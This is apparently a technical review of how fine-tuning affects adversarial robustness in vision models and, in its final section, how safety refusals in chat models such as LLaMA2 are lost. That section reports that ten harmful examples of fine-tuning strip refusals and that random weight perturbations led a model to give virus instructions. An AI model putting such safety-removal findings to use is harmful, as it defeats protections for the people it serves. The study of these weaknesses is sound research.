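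Fine-tuning may have moved the layer by less than 10% of its norm, in a less damaging direction, or both. Distinguishing these explanations requires more than the accuracies: it requires measuring how far the layer moved and comparing the damage with that of a worst-case change of the same norm.

There is some evidence that the direction of the weight change mattered. When Zhu and colleagues gradually moved the least critical layer from its original to its fine-tuned weights, robust accuracy first rose by about 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning the most critical layer could also improve both clean and robust accuracy. This can happen if the robust loss falls as the weights move in the fine-tuning direction. A worst-case score cannot detect such a fall, because it measures only how much the loss can rise.

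The most critical layer was in the last residual block, but Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last blocks of a different robust network and found that it kept its robustness. Fine-tuning a layer with a high score therefore does not necessarily reduce robustness much.

The comparison in the table is flawed, however, because Zhu and colleagues cannot have selected all the fine-tuned models by the same rule. The row for the least critical layer is identical to RiFT's main result, which includes interpolation, but the other fine-tuned models have robust accuracies between 52.48% and 52.75%, all below the 53.53% that step 3 requires. Zhu and colleagues report that α usually ends up between 0.6 and 0.9, so the least critical layer probably also benefited from having its weights moved part of the way back to their original values.

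The 1.17-point difference between the least and most critical layers thus mixes the effect of the layer with the effect of interpolation. The paper's plots allow a fairer comparison because they show clean and robust accuracy along the whole interpolation path for each choice of layers. Zhu and colleagues report that robustness held along this path only when the least critical layer was fine-tuned, and that fine-tuning the most critical layer gave the worst trade-off. This supports the ordering of the layers, but not the exact size of the difference.

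The ordering of the other rows is less certain. Robust accuracy was only 0.18 points lower after fine-tuning the most critical layer than after fine-tuning all layers. Zhu and colleagues averaged three runs and report standard deviations of up to 0.20 points, so this difference could be due to chance.

All these robust accuracies are the worst result from three runs of ten-step PGD. The conference version states that RiFT also works under AutoAttack but gives no figures. Fine-tuning can weaken PGD attacks by making a model more confident, and this effect could explain differences as small as a gain of 0.3 points or a safety margin of 0.1.

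### Two uncritical layers together

If each uncritical layer is safe to fine-tune alone, fine-tuning several at once might also be safe. Zhu and colleagues tried this on the same ResNet-18.

| Number of least critical layers fine-tuned | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.44 | 53.65 |
| 2 | 83.41 | 52.47 |
| 3 | 83.59 | 52.22 |
| 5 | 83.70 | 52.35 |

Fine-tuning the two least critical layers left robust accuracy at 52.47%, almost the same as after fine-tuning the most critical layer alone and slightly below the 52.66% after fine-tuning all the layers.

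Single-layer scores do not add up because each one assumes that the rest of the network stays fixed. Suppose two layers move by d₁ and d₂. Leaving out the slope, the rise in loss is approximately

½ d₁ᵀH₁₁d₁ + ½ d₂ᵀH₂₂d₂ + d₁ᵀH₁₂d₂

where H₁₁ and H₂₂ are the parts of the Hessian for each layer and H₁₂ is the part that links them. The first two terms describe what happens when each layer moves alone. The last appears only when both move, and no single-layer score measures it.

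In a two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² and weights starting at (1, 1), raising either weight alone by 10% increases the loss by 0.005. Raising both by 10% makes their product 1.21 and increases the loss by about 0.022, more than twice the sum of the separate increases.

Interpolation also complicates this comparison. The one-layer row again matches the interpolated result, while the other rows fall below the minimum that step 3 allows. Robust accuracy drops by 1.18 points from one layer to two, but by only 0.12 from two to five. Interpolating only the one-layer result would produce a single large drop like this, so the experiment does not show how much damage came from combining layers.

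Zhu and colleagues suggest extending the score to groups of layers. That would capture the linking term, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. A network with 20 layers has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) uses single-layer scores of the same form to select several layers of a pre-trained model, then fine-tunes them together on unaltered images. Its selection rule therefore does not account for how the layers interact.

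### SAFER, which trains the sharpest layers

In *SAFER*, Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead trained only the sharpest layers, which reduced robust overfitting in vision transformers. The same group's earlier *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (2025) used adversarial images to fine-tune only the layers that mainly learned features an attacker can exploit.

SAFER starts with ordinary adversarial training of the whole network, then proceeds as follows.

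1. Generate adversarial images for a small batch and compute the gradient gᵢ of the robust loss for every layer.
2. Rank the layers by the length of gᵢ and select roughly the top 5%. In two of the smaller transformers, this means 2 layers out of 36.
3. Freeze the other layers and train the selected ones with SAM on adversarial images.
4. Rank the layers again every ten epochs, since different layers may have become the sharpest.

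To rank layers, Gopal and colleagues simplify worst-case sharpness, the largest rise in robust loss when one layer's weights change by at most ρ. SAM's first-order approximation reduces this to ρ‖gᵢ‖, where gᵢ is the gradient of the robust loss with respect to layer i's weights. Since ρ is the same for every layer, the ranking depends only on the length of the gradient.

SAFER's score measures slope but not curvature, so a layer at the bottom of a very narrow valley would score zero. The score also doesn't account for the layer's size. Suppose one layer has norm 20 and gradient length 0.1, and another has norm 2 and gradient length 0.5. SAFER ranks the second higher. But if each layer could move by 10% of its norm, as in RiFT, the loss would rise by about 0.2 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second, which reverses the order.

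The training in step 3 closely resembles AWP limited to a few layers. Like AWP, it reuses the adversarial images computed for the unperturbed weights. The extra work makes each epoch about 3% longer.

Gopal and colleagues compared SAFER with adversarial training of all layers, using either ordinary gradient descent or SAM. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, at an attack limit of 0.03 (about 8/255).

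| Model | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | All layers, ordinary | 75.46 | 48.10 | 43.62 |
| DeiT-Ti | All layers, SAM | 77.12 | 54.45 | 45.12 |
| DeiT-Ti | SAFER | 82.36 | 68.50 | 50.12 |
| ViT-S | All layers, ordinary | 79.59 | 50.86 | 46.37 |
| ViT-S | All layers, SAM | 80.11 | 52.10 | 48.11 |
| ViT-S | SAFER | 83.40 | 68.89 | 50.12 |
| Swin-B | All layers, ordinary | 83.36 | 50.19 | 46.89 |
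| Swin-B | SAFER | 86.78 | 53.65 | 52.00 |

SAFER improved clean accuracy and accuracy under both attacks on all three models. It raised AutoAttack accuracy over applying SAM to all layers by 5 points for DeiT-Ti and 2 for ViT-S. On CIFAR-100, SAFER gave ViT-S no gain over SAM (25.50% compared with 25.52%).

The PGD results look much better than the AutoAttack results but are less trustworthy. DeiT-Ti's accuracy was 4.5 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack with ordinary adversarial training, and 18.4 points higher with SAFER. SAFER apparently made PGD a weaker test of this model, so most of the 20-point gain under PGD was not a gain in robustness.

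Gopal and colleagues argue that the PGD attacks had converged, because raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered DeiT-Ti's accuracy by less than half a point. But extra steps would not strengthen the attack if PGD were following a poor gradient. Accuracy was also higher when the attack images came from another model, which they take as evidence against hidden gradients. This result is reassuring, but it does not explain why AutoAttack succeeds on so many more images.

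In the supplement to *SAFER*, DeiT-Ti trained with SAFER was only about 28% accurate under FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which gives a higher accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail, so accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than under FAB if both allow equally large changes to the image. Either the FAB test allowed larger changes or one of the figures is wrong.

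### Whether the choice of layers matters

The ablations in *SAFER* test the selection rule more directly. When Gopal and colleagues trained randomly chosen layers instead of the sharpest ones, AutoAttack accuracy was 4.7 points lower for DeiT-Ti, 3.9 lower for ViT-S and 7.6 lower for Swin-B. Training a few layers with SAM was therefore not enough by itself. They did not test the least sharp layers in this comparison, so it does not show whether those would be the worst choice.

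Keeping the initially selected layers throughout fine-tuning also reduced AutoAttack accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.9 points. Gopal and colleagues suggest that once training has flattened one layer, another becomes more prone to overfitting. DeiT-Ti and ViT-S also performed worse when more than two layers were selected, which they attribute to more weights being harder to optimize with SAM.

In over 1,000 runs per network, batches of only 50 images gave consistent rankings, and the sharpest layers were nearly the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, on clean images, selecting layers by gradient length alone did worse than also trying layers with small gradients from time to time. Otherwise, noise in individual batches can keep a layer from ever being selected, even if it becomes important later.

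Gopal and colleagues also tested RiFT on CIFAR-10, measuring robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. RiFT raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 53.63% to 54.65% but lowered a WideResNet's from 57.40% to 55.01%. It lowered the transformers' accuracy more, from 48.10% to 44.32% for DeiT-Ti and from 50.86% to 45.93% for ViT-S. They conclude that selection measures designed for convolutional networks do not suit transformers.

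Drops of this size should not occur if RiFT's third step, interpolation, uses the same attack, because the developer can always move back to the original weights. The comparison may have left out interpolation or used a different test to choose the stopping point. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the complete method, but it suggests that choosing an uncritical layer is not enough to protect a transformer.

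### Why both rules can be right

RiFT avoids sharp layers and SAFER seeks them out, but they train on different images for different purposes.

| | RiFT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|
| Layers trained | The least sharp one | The sharpest 5%, chosen again every ten epochs |
| Training images | Unaltered | Adversarial |
| Main aim | Raise clean accuracy and keep existing robustness | Raise robustness and reduce robust overfitting |
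| Layer score | Largest rise in robust loss found within 10% of the layer's norm | Length of the robust loss gradient |
| What protects robustness | Interpolation back to an acceptable robust accuracy | Training directly on the robust loss |

If one layer's weights change by a small amount dᵢ, the robust loss changes by about gᵢ·dᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the robust loss with respect to those weights. A gradient step of size η on adversarial images moves the weights against gᵢ and lowers the robust loss by about η‖gᵢ‖², so the layer with the largest gradient offers the largest improvement. A step on clean images moves the weights against the clean-loss gradient cᵢ and changes the robust loss by about −ηgᵢ·cᵢ. The robust loss therefore rises if the two gradients point in partly opposite directions.

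Suppose the learning rate η is 0.01 and the robust gradient has length 5 in a sharp layer and 0.5 in a flat one. A step on adversarial images lowers the robust loss by 0.25 in the sharp layer but only 0.0025 in the flat one. Suppose also that the clean gradient has length 5 in both layers and a cosine of −0.2 with the robust gradient. A step on clean images then raises the robust loss by 0.05 in the sharp layer and 0.005 in the flat one. In this example, the sharp layer is the better choice for adversarial training, but clean fine-tuning reduces robustness less if it updates the flat layer.

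In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and identified the 5% of individual weights with the largest robust loss gradients. Setting these weights to zero cut robust accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.48%. Zeroing the high-gradient weights also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so they mattered for performance on unperturbed images too.

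The weights whose removal did the most damage were also the most useful to train. Starting from a model with no robustness, Wang and colleagues selected 5% of the weights in the main layers, froze the rest and trained on adversarial images. Selecting the weights with the largest robust gradients gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 41.61%, compared with 41.16% for training every weight. On two other transformers, the same method scored 2 to 3 points lower than full training.

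Selecting weights by their clean gradients gave a robust accuracy of 25.36% under PGD, compared with 44.41% for robust gradients and 11.92% for random selection. The two gradient-based selections shared about 31% of their weights, whereas two random selections would share about 5%.

If the same holds for a model that is already robust, clean fine-tuning would have many of its largest gradients on weights that matter less for robustness, but it would still affect the critical weights more than a random change would. This would fit the ResNet-18 results, where fine-tuning the most critical layer did some harm but far less than the worst case.

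Fine-tuning a robust classifier on ordinary photographs resembles RiFT's setting rather than SAFER's, so there is reason to avoid the sharpest layers. But RiFT fine-tunes on unaltered images from the dataset used for adversarial training, with the same labels. The clean and robust gradients may agree more in that case than on a new task.

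## Learning new tasks without losing robustness

Unlike RiFT, most fine-tuning uses new images and often new classes, so researchers need to measure robustness on the old and new tasks separately. Papers often report only one. A model can resist attacks on the new task after losing its robustness on the old one, or keep its old robustness because it barely learned the new task.

### Robustness on the new task

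Li and colleagues measured robustness only on the new task. Their study, which includes the Caltech256 run described earlier, covers 231 fine-tuned vision transformers, seven fine-tuning methods and six datasets, five of which they used for adversarial attacks. The methods are full fine-tuning, linear probing, LoRA, BitFit and three that add small trainable parts to a frozen network (Adapter, Compacter and IA3).

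Every run started from a transformer that had no adversarial training, so the study does not show how much robustness an adversarially trained model would lose. Li and colleagues leave that to future work. The attacks were also weak, with perturbations limited to 1/255.

With every method, robustness first improved along with accuracy, peaked within three epochs and then declined. The decline was gentle on CIFAR-10, whose classes all appear in the pre-training data. It was steep on Caltech256, and also on CUB200 and Stanford Dogs, which require fine distinctions between bird species and between dog breeds, respectively.

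To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against robustness throughout each run. They dropped any point for which another point was better on both measures, then calculated the area under the curve formed by the rest. A larger area means a better trade-off.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
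| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| IA3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter suits complex ones. The evidence for preferring Compacter on complex tasks is thin, because BitFit came within 0.01 of it on all three of the harder datasets. Linear probing did poorly even though it leaves almost the whole network unchanged. It adapted too little to the new task to be accurate, and low accuracy also limits robust accuracy.

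Li and colleagues use a simple model to try to explain why updating more weights could reduce robustness. A linear classifier gives each of d weakly informative inputs a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of these weights. They calculate that the classifier can reach 99% accuracy if each input carries an average signal of at least 2.33/√(k + d). By this calculation, updating every weight would let the classifier rely on weaker and more fragile inputs. However, the calculation treats the old and added weights as if they multiplied independent inputs. When k = d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which changes no decisions, so the required signal remains 2.33/√d.

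### Measuring what a model keeps

Adversarially trained models lose robustness when they are fine-tuned, even if the fine-tuning is also adversarial. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers against one type of attack, then fine-tuned them on the same images against new types, such as attacks that bend the image or shift its colours. Fine-tuning on a new attack reduced robustness to earlier ones.

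Their remedy penalizes the distance between a model's class scores on an unaltered image and on its attacked version. In a sequence that included Euclidean, bending and colour attacks, the penalty raised the share of images that the model classified correctly under every attack by 5.48 percentage points. A theorem motivates the penalty by showing that the gap between a model's robust losses under two attacks is small if neither attack moves the scores far. The theorem compares two attacks on the same weights, so it doesn't limit how much fine-tuning can change either loss.

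In continual learning, a network learns several tasks in turn. Researchers usually measure forgetting as backward transfer, which is the average change in accuracy on the earlier tasks between when the network finished learning each one and the end of the whole sequence. A value of −20 points means accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 20 points on average.

Backward transfer can look good because a model had little robustness to lose. To check for this, one can recover the average accuracy just after each task. With T tasks of equal size,

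average just after learning = final average − (T − 1)/T × backward transfer

If a model finishes training on five tasks with an average robust accuracy of 20% and a backward transfer of −50 points, its robust accuracy averaged 60% just after learning each task. A second model with the same final accuracy and a backward transfer of −10 points would have averaged only 28%, so it forgot less but ended up no more robust.

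### Preserving how the old model responds to attacks

*Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) introduces FLAIR, a method for classifiers that learn new classes in stages. FLAIR is designed to preserve a loss that is flat with respect to the inputs, not the weights.

A ResNet-18 trained on five tasks in sequence, each with two of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Every stage used adversarial images with perturbations limited to 8/255. In the main version of the test, the network could not revisit images from earlier tasks, but at the end it had to choose among all ten classes.

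FLAIR keeps a copy of the network from before the new task and uses it as a teacher. For each image x with an adversarial version x′, the loss has three parts.

1. Train the scores for the new classes on x′ and leave the scores for old classes out of this term. An attack on a new image often raises the score of an old class, so ordinary cross-entropy would push the old scores down and speed up forgetting.
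2. Match the old-class scores on x′ to those of the teacher.
3. Match the change in output between x and x′ to the teacher's change. Cho and colleagues call this flatness-preserving distillation.

The third part rests on a Taylor expansion. If f is the network's output and δ = x′ − x, then

f(x′) − f(x) ≈ ∇f·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where ∇f and H are now the gradient and Hessian with respect to the input. Matching the left side gives the new network some information about the teacher's local shape without the expense of computing a Hessian.

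That information is limited because the match covers only one attack direction per image and only the sum of the slope and curvature terms. For example, a slope term of 0.2 with no curvature gives the same output change as slope and curvature terms of 0.1 each. Without stored images, the match is also made on images from the new task, in the hope that it carries over to the old ones.

Cho and colleagues measured how far the input gradients and Hessians on old test images had moved by the end of the sequence. On CIFAR-10, flatness-preserving distillation reduced the average gradient change from 0.964 to 0.582 and the average Hessian change from 1.139 to 0.665. With plain adversarial training, the changes were 1.641 and 2.184. These figures measure change rather than sharpness, so a network that became flatter on old images would also score badly.

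The next table shows how much robustness each version gained on new tasks and how much remained at the end. The first column of figures comes from the formula above.

| Training on split CIFAR-10, no stored images | PGD accuracy just after each task (%) | PGD accuracy after all five (%) | AutoAttack accuracy after all five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 74.2 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
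| Parts 1 and 2 | 39.3 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Parts 1, 2 and 3 (FLAIR) | 36.1 | 18.4 | 17.0 |
| Parts 1 and 2, with data augmentation | 47.1 | 20.1 | 18.1 |
| FLAIR, with data augmentation | 42.1 | 22.4 | 20.5 |

Plain adversarial training forgot almost everything. Its final clean accuracy was 18.98%, just below the 20% that a network could reach by recognizing only the last two classes. This forgetting partly explains its high accuracy after each task, because a network that no longer predicts old classes only has to choose between the two new ones, while FLAIR has to choose among all the classes so far.

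Adding flatness-preserving distillation to the first two parts improved backward transfer from −28.41 to −22.09 points. Most of this improvement came from a 3.2-point drop in robustness on newly learned tasks. Final robustness rose by 1.8 points under PGD and 1.2 under AutoAttack. This gain is probably real, since FLAIR's AutoAttack accuracy varied by less than half a point across four runs, but it is much smaller than the improvement in backward transfer.

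Storing 2,000 old images helped more, raising FLAIR's final AutoAttack accuracy to 27.65%, compared with 23.86% for plain adversarial training with the same images. On CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks, the corresponding accuracies were 13.45% and 7.20%.

### Blocking updates that disturb old tasks

Another approach restricts the direction in which the weights may move. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, built on gradient projection memory (GPM), a method that protects a network's outputs on old tasks. If the rows of X are the old inputs to a layer and ΔW is the change to its weights, then the layer's outputs stay the same when

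X ΔW = 0

A weight update can leave a classifier's outputs on unaltered images unchanged and still make it less robust. Suppose a classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights (1, 0), and an old image (1, 0) is classified correctly when its score is positive. Raising w₂ from 0 to 10 leaves the score at 1, so the clean loss on this image is flat in that direction. But if an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the lowest score they can reach falls from 0.9 to −0.1, which flips the decision and raises the robust loss.

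Ru and colleagues add a second condition, which preserves the gradient of each layer's output with respect to the original image:

(∂X/∂image) ΔW = 0

Their method, double gradient projection (DGP), works as follows.

1. Train the first task with a defence that makes the outputs less sensitive to the input. In the main experiments, this is a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
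2. After training, collect each layer's inputs and their gradients with respect to the image. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in each set.
3. Add these directions to a pool P for that layer.
4. On the next task, remove the protected part of every weight gradient G before updating the weights: G ← G − GPPᵀ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 after each task.

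The gradient of the first layer's input with respect to the image is the identity matrix, so the second condition allows no update to that layer. Ru and colleagues found that freezing this layer badly limited later learning, so they gave each task its own first layer. The network therefore needs to be told which task each image belongs to, which makes the setting easier than FLAIR's.

They also weakened the second condition to save computation, preserving the sum of the gradient over all pixels rather than its value at each pixel. Gradients of (0.1, −0.1) and (10, −10) have the same sum, but the second gives an attacker a hundred times as much influence. The weaker condition therefore does not guarantee robustness, and only experiments can show whether it helps.

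Comparing GPM with DGP isolates the effect of protecting the input gradients. Ru and colleagues trained networks on ten tasks in sequence, and every method in the table used the same defence. In Permuted MNIST, each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits differently, while each task in Split-CIFAR100 has ten new classes. The AutoAttack limits were 20/255 for Permuted MNIST and 2/255 for Split-CIFAR100. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an older method that penalizes changes to important weights.

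| Dataset | Method | AutoAttack accuracy just after each task (%) | AutoAttack accuracy after all ten (%) | Clean accuracy after all ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Ordinary gradient descent | 81.6 | 14.1 | 36.8 |
| Permuted MNIST | EWC | 81.7 | 39.4 | 84.9 |
| Permuted MNIST | GPM | 80.3 | 70.4 | 97.2 |
| Permuted MNIST | DGP | 82.5 | 81.6 | 97.6 |
| Split-CIFAR100 | Ordinary gradient descent | 50.8 | 10.3 | 19.4 |
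| Split-CIFAR100 | EWC | 51.3 | 12.6 | 30.5 |
| Split-CIFAR100 | GPM | 46.1 | 34.4 | 53.7 |
| Split-CIFAR100 | DGP | 47.4 | 36.6 | 48.0 |

The figures for accuracy just after each task again follow from backward transfer, and rounding makes them uncertain by about half a point.

On Permuted MNIST, DGP kept almost all the robustness it had gained, while GPM lost about ten points despite having nearly the same clean accuracy. As in the two-input example, protecting clean outputs did not preserve robustness. On Rotated MNIST, DGP ended with 81.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 68.8% for GPM.

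The benefit was much smaller on Split-CIFAR100. DGP raised final AutoAttack accuracy by 2.2 points over GPM but lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. Ru and colleagues suggest that protecting more directions leaves less room to learn. They chose smaller attack limits than usual because, under stronger attacks, robustness collapsed after two or three new tasks with every method, including their own.

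Weaker attacks gave misleading results in these experiments. GEM, a method that stores old examples, scored 75.5% under PGD on Permuted MNIST but 12.1% under AutoAttack. On Split-CIFAR100, several methods scored higher under a one-step attack than on unaltered images, which suggests an error in that test.

### Penalizing movement in sharp directions

Neither FLAIR nor DGP measures sharpness in weight space, but EWC uses something close to it. EWC multiplies the squared change in each weight by that weight's Fisher information, which approximates the curvature of the training loss when a model fits its data well. With Fᵢ for the Fisher information and dᵢ for the change in weight i, the penalty is proportional to

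Σ Fᵢdᵢ²

This resembles the second-order estimate of the damage from fine-tuning, ½dᵀHd, with every interaction between weights left out.

EWC reduced the loss of robustness on Permuted MNIST but made little difference on Split-CIFAR100. It also failed when Cho and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. Without stored images, the combination had a final AutoAttack accuracy of 8.16% on split CIFAR-10, about half that of adversarial training alone.

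A simple curvature penalty was not enough to retain robustness on the harder image tasks, but weight-space curvature may still matter. EWC ignores interactions between individual weights, and Zhu and colleagues' experiment with two uncritical layers showed that interactions can matter when several parts of a network move together. Ru and colleagues add that EWC's penalty and the robustness penalty may pull the weights in conflicting directions.

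### GRACE and the three terms of its bound

GRACE controls several factors at once. *The Geometry of Robustness* introduces it for fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the main experiment, a CLIP vision transformer learns to classify ImageNet. The original CLIP has 0.00% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation limit of 4/255, so the experiment measures how much robustness the model gains. The model could still lose clean accuracy on other datasets and on unusual images.

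The theory behind GRACE considers three average losses: on ordinary images, on images from a shifted distribution and on adversarial images. Its theorem bounds the largest of them:

largest loss ≤ clean training loss + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2nσ²) + ln(2n/p)/(2n) + (σ²/2)·Tr(H) + D + λ*

Here θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, n is the number of training examples, σ is the size of random noise on the weights, and the bound is supposed to hold with probability 1 − p. H is the Hessian of the largest loss with respect to the weights. D measures how much the three image distributions differ, and λ* is the error of the best single classifier for all of them. The bound is a reason to keep the weights close to their original values, flatten the loss and make features similar across the three kinds of image.

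The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth in the weights, with a bounded Hessian. It also assumes that the features have length 1 and move at most a fixed multiple of the distance the weights move. Liu and colleagues showed that the gradient of the robust loss can jump when the worst attack changes, so the smoothness assumption is doubtful for that loss.

The proof also has a gap. It starts from the standard PAC-Bayes inequality, which puts the distance and probability terms under a square root, but the theorem omits the root without justification. If the quantity under the root is 0.01, the correct term is 0.1, not 0.01. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason for choosing the three factors than as a guarantee.

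Each training step in GRACE works as follows.

1. Compute the clean loss and the features of the unaltered images.
2. Create adversarial images with ten steps of PGD.
3. Search for a small weight perturbation that raises the loss on these images, as in AWP. The perturbation has low rank, and layers with higher estimated curvature receive a higher rank.
4. Compute three feature vectors for each image: from the unaltered image, from the adversarial image, and from the network with perturbed weights. Penalize the volume of the box these vectors span.
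5. Update only the LoRA matrices, using the clean loss, the loss from step 3 and the volume penalty.

The volume penalty is weaker than it looks because three vectors span no volume whenever they lie in a plane. For example, if the clean and weight-perturbed features are identical, the volume is zero even when the adversarial features point in a completely different direction.

The table compares GRACE with ordinary fine-tuning and two adversarial methods. TeCoA trains the model to match attacked images to the correct text, and PMG-AFT also keeps the model close to the original CLIP. All figures are percentages. The eight other datasets were not used for fine-tuning.

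| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Eight other datasets, clean | Eight other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 63.35 | 0.00 | 59.31 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86 | 0.00 | 57.21 | 0.00 |
| TeCoA | 52.54 | 24.40 | 38.75 | 20.78 |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20 | 26.80 | 45.18 | 22.00 |
| GRACE | 74.21 | 25.44 | 59.61 | 21.10 |

GRACE gained about as much robustness as the other adversarial methods while keeping far more clean accuracy. However, its accuracy on the artistic images of ImageNet-R fell from 68.83% to 58.53%. Robust accuracy was measured with only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, the cross-entropy version of PGD, and might be lower under all four.

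### Did lower curvature make GRACE robust?

*The Geometry of Robustness* reports curvature for two adversarial methods, TeCoA and GRACE, and both ended in flatter regions than ordinary fine-tuning or WiSE-FT, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was 1.8 for TeCoA and 1.6 for GRACE, compared with 3.5 for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.3 for WiSE-FT. The paper's table gives these values in units of 10⁴ and its text in units of 10³, but the order of the methods is the same.

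These four values cannot show that flatness protects robustness during fine-tuning, because they describe the curvature of the training loss at the end of each run, and no model started out robust. TeCoA's eigenvalue is almost as low as GRACE's even though TeCoA does not perturb the weights, so training on adversarial images may account for most of the difference. The values may also cover different sets of weights, because the paper computes curvature over the trainable weights and GRACE trains only the LoRA matrices.

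The main ablation has a similar problem. Its adversarial score averages accuracy under attack with clean accuracy on ImageNet-A and a related set of difficult photographs, which is why the original CLIP scores 8.8 despite having no robustness. Adding the weight-perturbation component to LoRA raised this score from 8.2 to 17.2, or to 22.2 when the rank depended on curvature. But this component introduces adversarial images and weight perturbations together, and TeCoA with LoRA scored 22.5 without perturbing the weights, slightly above the full GRACE method at 22.4. GRACE had higher clean accuracy, 74.2% against 60.0%, though its clean loss term may explain part of the difference.

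Better evidence comes from runs that all used adversarial images but varied the weight perturbation. Raising its maximum rank from 2 to 8 increased robust accuracy on ImageNet from 23.10% to 26.80% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Raising the curvature threshold for strong perturbations from the 40th to the 80th percentile increased robust accuracy from 20.90% to 25.44%, which suggests that concentrating on the sharpest layers helps. This agrees with SAFER's results, although GRACE also estimates curvature from squared gradients and so partly measures slope. No run used adversarial images without any weight perturbation.

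Distance from the original weights did not reliably predict what the model kept either. The paper reports a correlation of −0.82 between this distance and clean accuracy on the eight other datasets, but there are large exceptions. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 38% of their original length and lowered accuracy on those datasets by 2.1 points, while PMG-AFT moved them by only 13% and lowered it by 14.1 points.

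## Random, fine-tuning and worst-case directions in language models

Studies of language models measure safety behaviour, mostly the refusal of harmful requests, rather than the robust loss. A typical test sends the model a plainly worded harmful request and records whether it refuses. Because the request isn't altered to trick the model, the result is closer to clean accuracy than to robust accuracy. A model that still refuses such requests after fine-tuning may have become easier to fool with an adversarial prompt.

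The gap between random and worst-case directions can also grow with the number of weights. In the earlier network of 10,000 weights with one sharp direction, the worst-case rise in loss was 10,000 times the random average. A language model has billions of weights, so its gap could be far larger.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open chat models along random directions and tested how safe the models remained. The models were LLaMA2, Mistral and Vicuna (about 7 billion weights each) and LLaMA3 (about 8 billion). The researchers drew each direction from a Gaussian distribution and rescaled each layer's part to the norm of that layer's weights. A distance of α = 0.1 therefore moves every layer by 10% of its own norm, much as in the tests of Stutz and colleagues.

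At each point, the model responded to 80 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection. Peng and colleagues searched the responses for typical refusal phrases. They counted every response without one as a successful attack, even though the requests contained no adversarial text.

All four models stayed about as safe as the original over a range of distances and then abruptly became unsafe. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin. The 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

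LLaMA2-7B-chat failed in different ways at different points along one random direction. At α = −0.25, it solved an arithmetic problem correctly but also gave instructions for creating and distributing viruses. At α = 0.25, it still refused the request about viruses but could no longer solve the arithmetic problem. At α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, it produced gibberish.

Gibberish contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword test counts it as a successful attack. But the chat model remained fluent up to about α = 0.4, so in part of the unsafe region the model still works and has stopped refusing. The test also miscounted some answers as refusals, because the pre-trained LLaMA2, which had no safety training, sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt. A basin also appeared when the answers were classified by LLaMAGuard 2, a language model trained to classify harmful content.

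### Harmful fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA2 and Vicuna on harmful examples. Ten examples raised the attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench requests from near zero to 85.2% for LLaMA2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. When they trained on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, both models remained safe.

To plot the path of harmful fine-tuning, they projected the weights saved after each epoch onto the line from the original to the final weights. The path began in a safe region and ended outside it. Any line from a safe model to an unsafe one must cross the edge of the safe region, so the plot does not explain why fine-tuning made the model unsafe. It also does not show how the distance to this edge compares with the width of the basin along random directions.

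Fine-tuning can do a lot of damage while moving the weights only a short distance. AdamW, the optimizer used, typically moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 50 steps, most weights would move by at most about 0.0005, so the total displacement in a model with 7.6 billion weights would be at most about 44. By comparison, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on each weight has a length of about 260.

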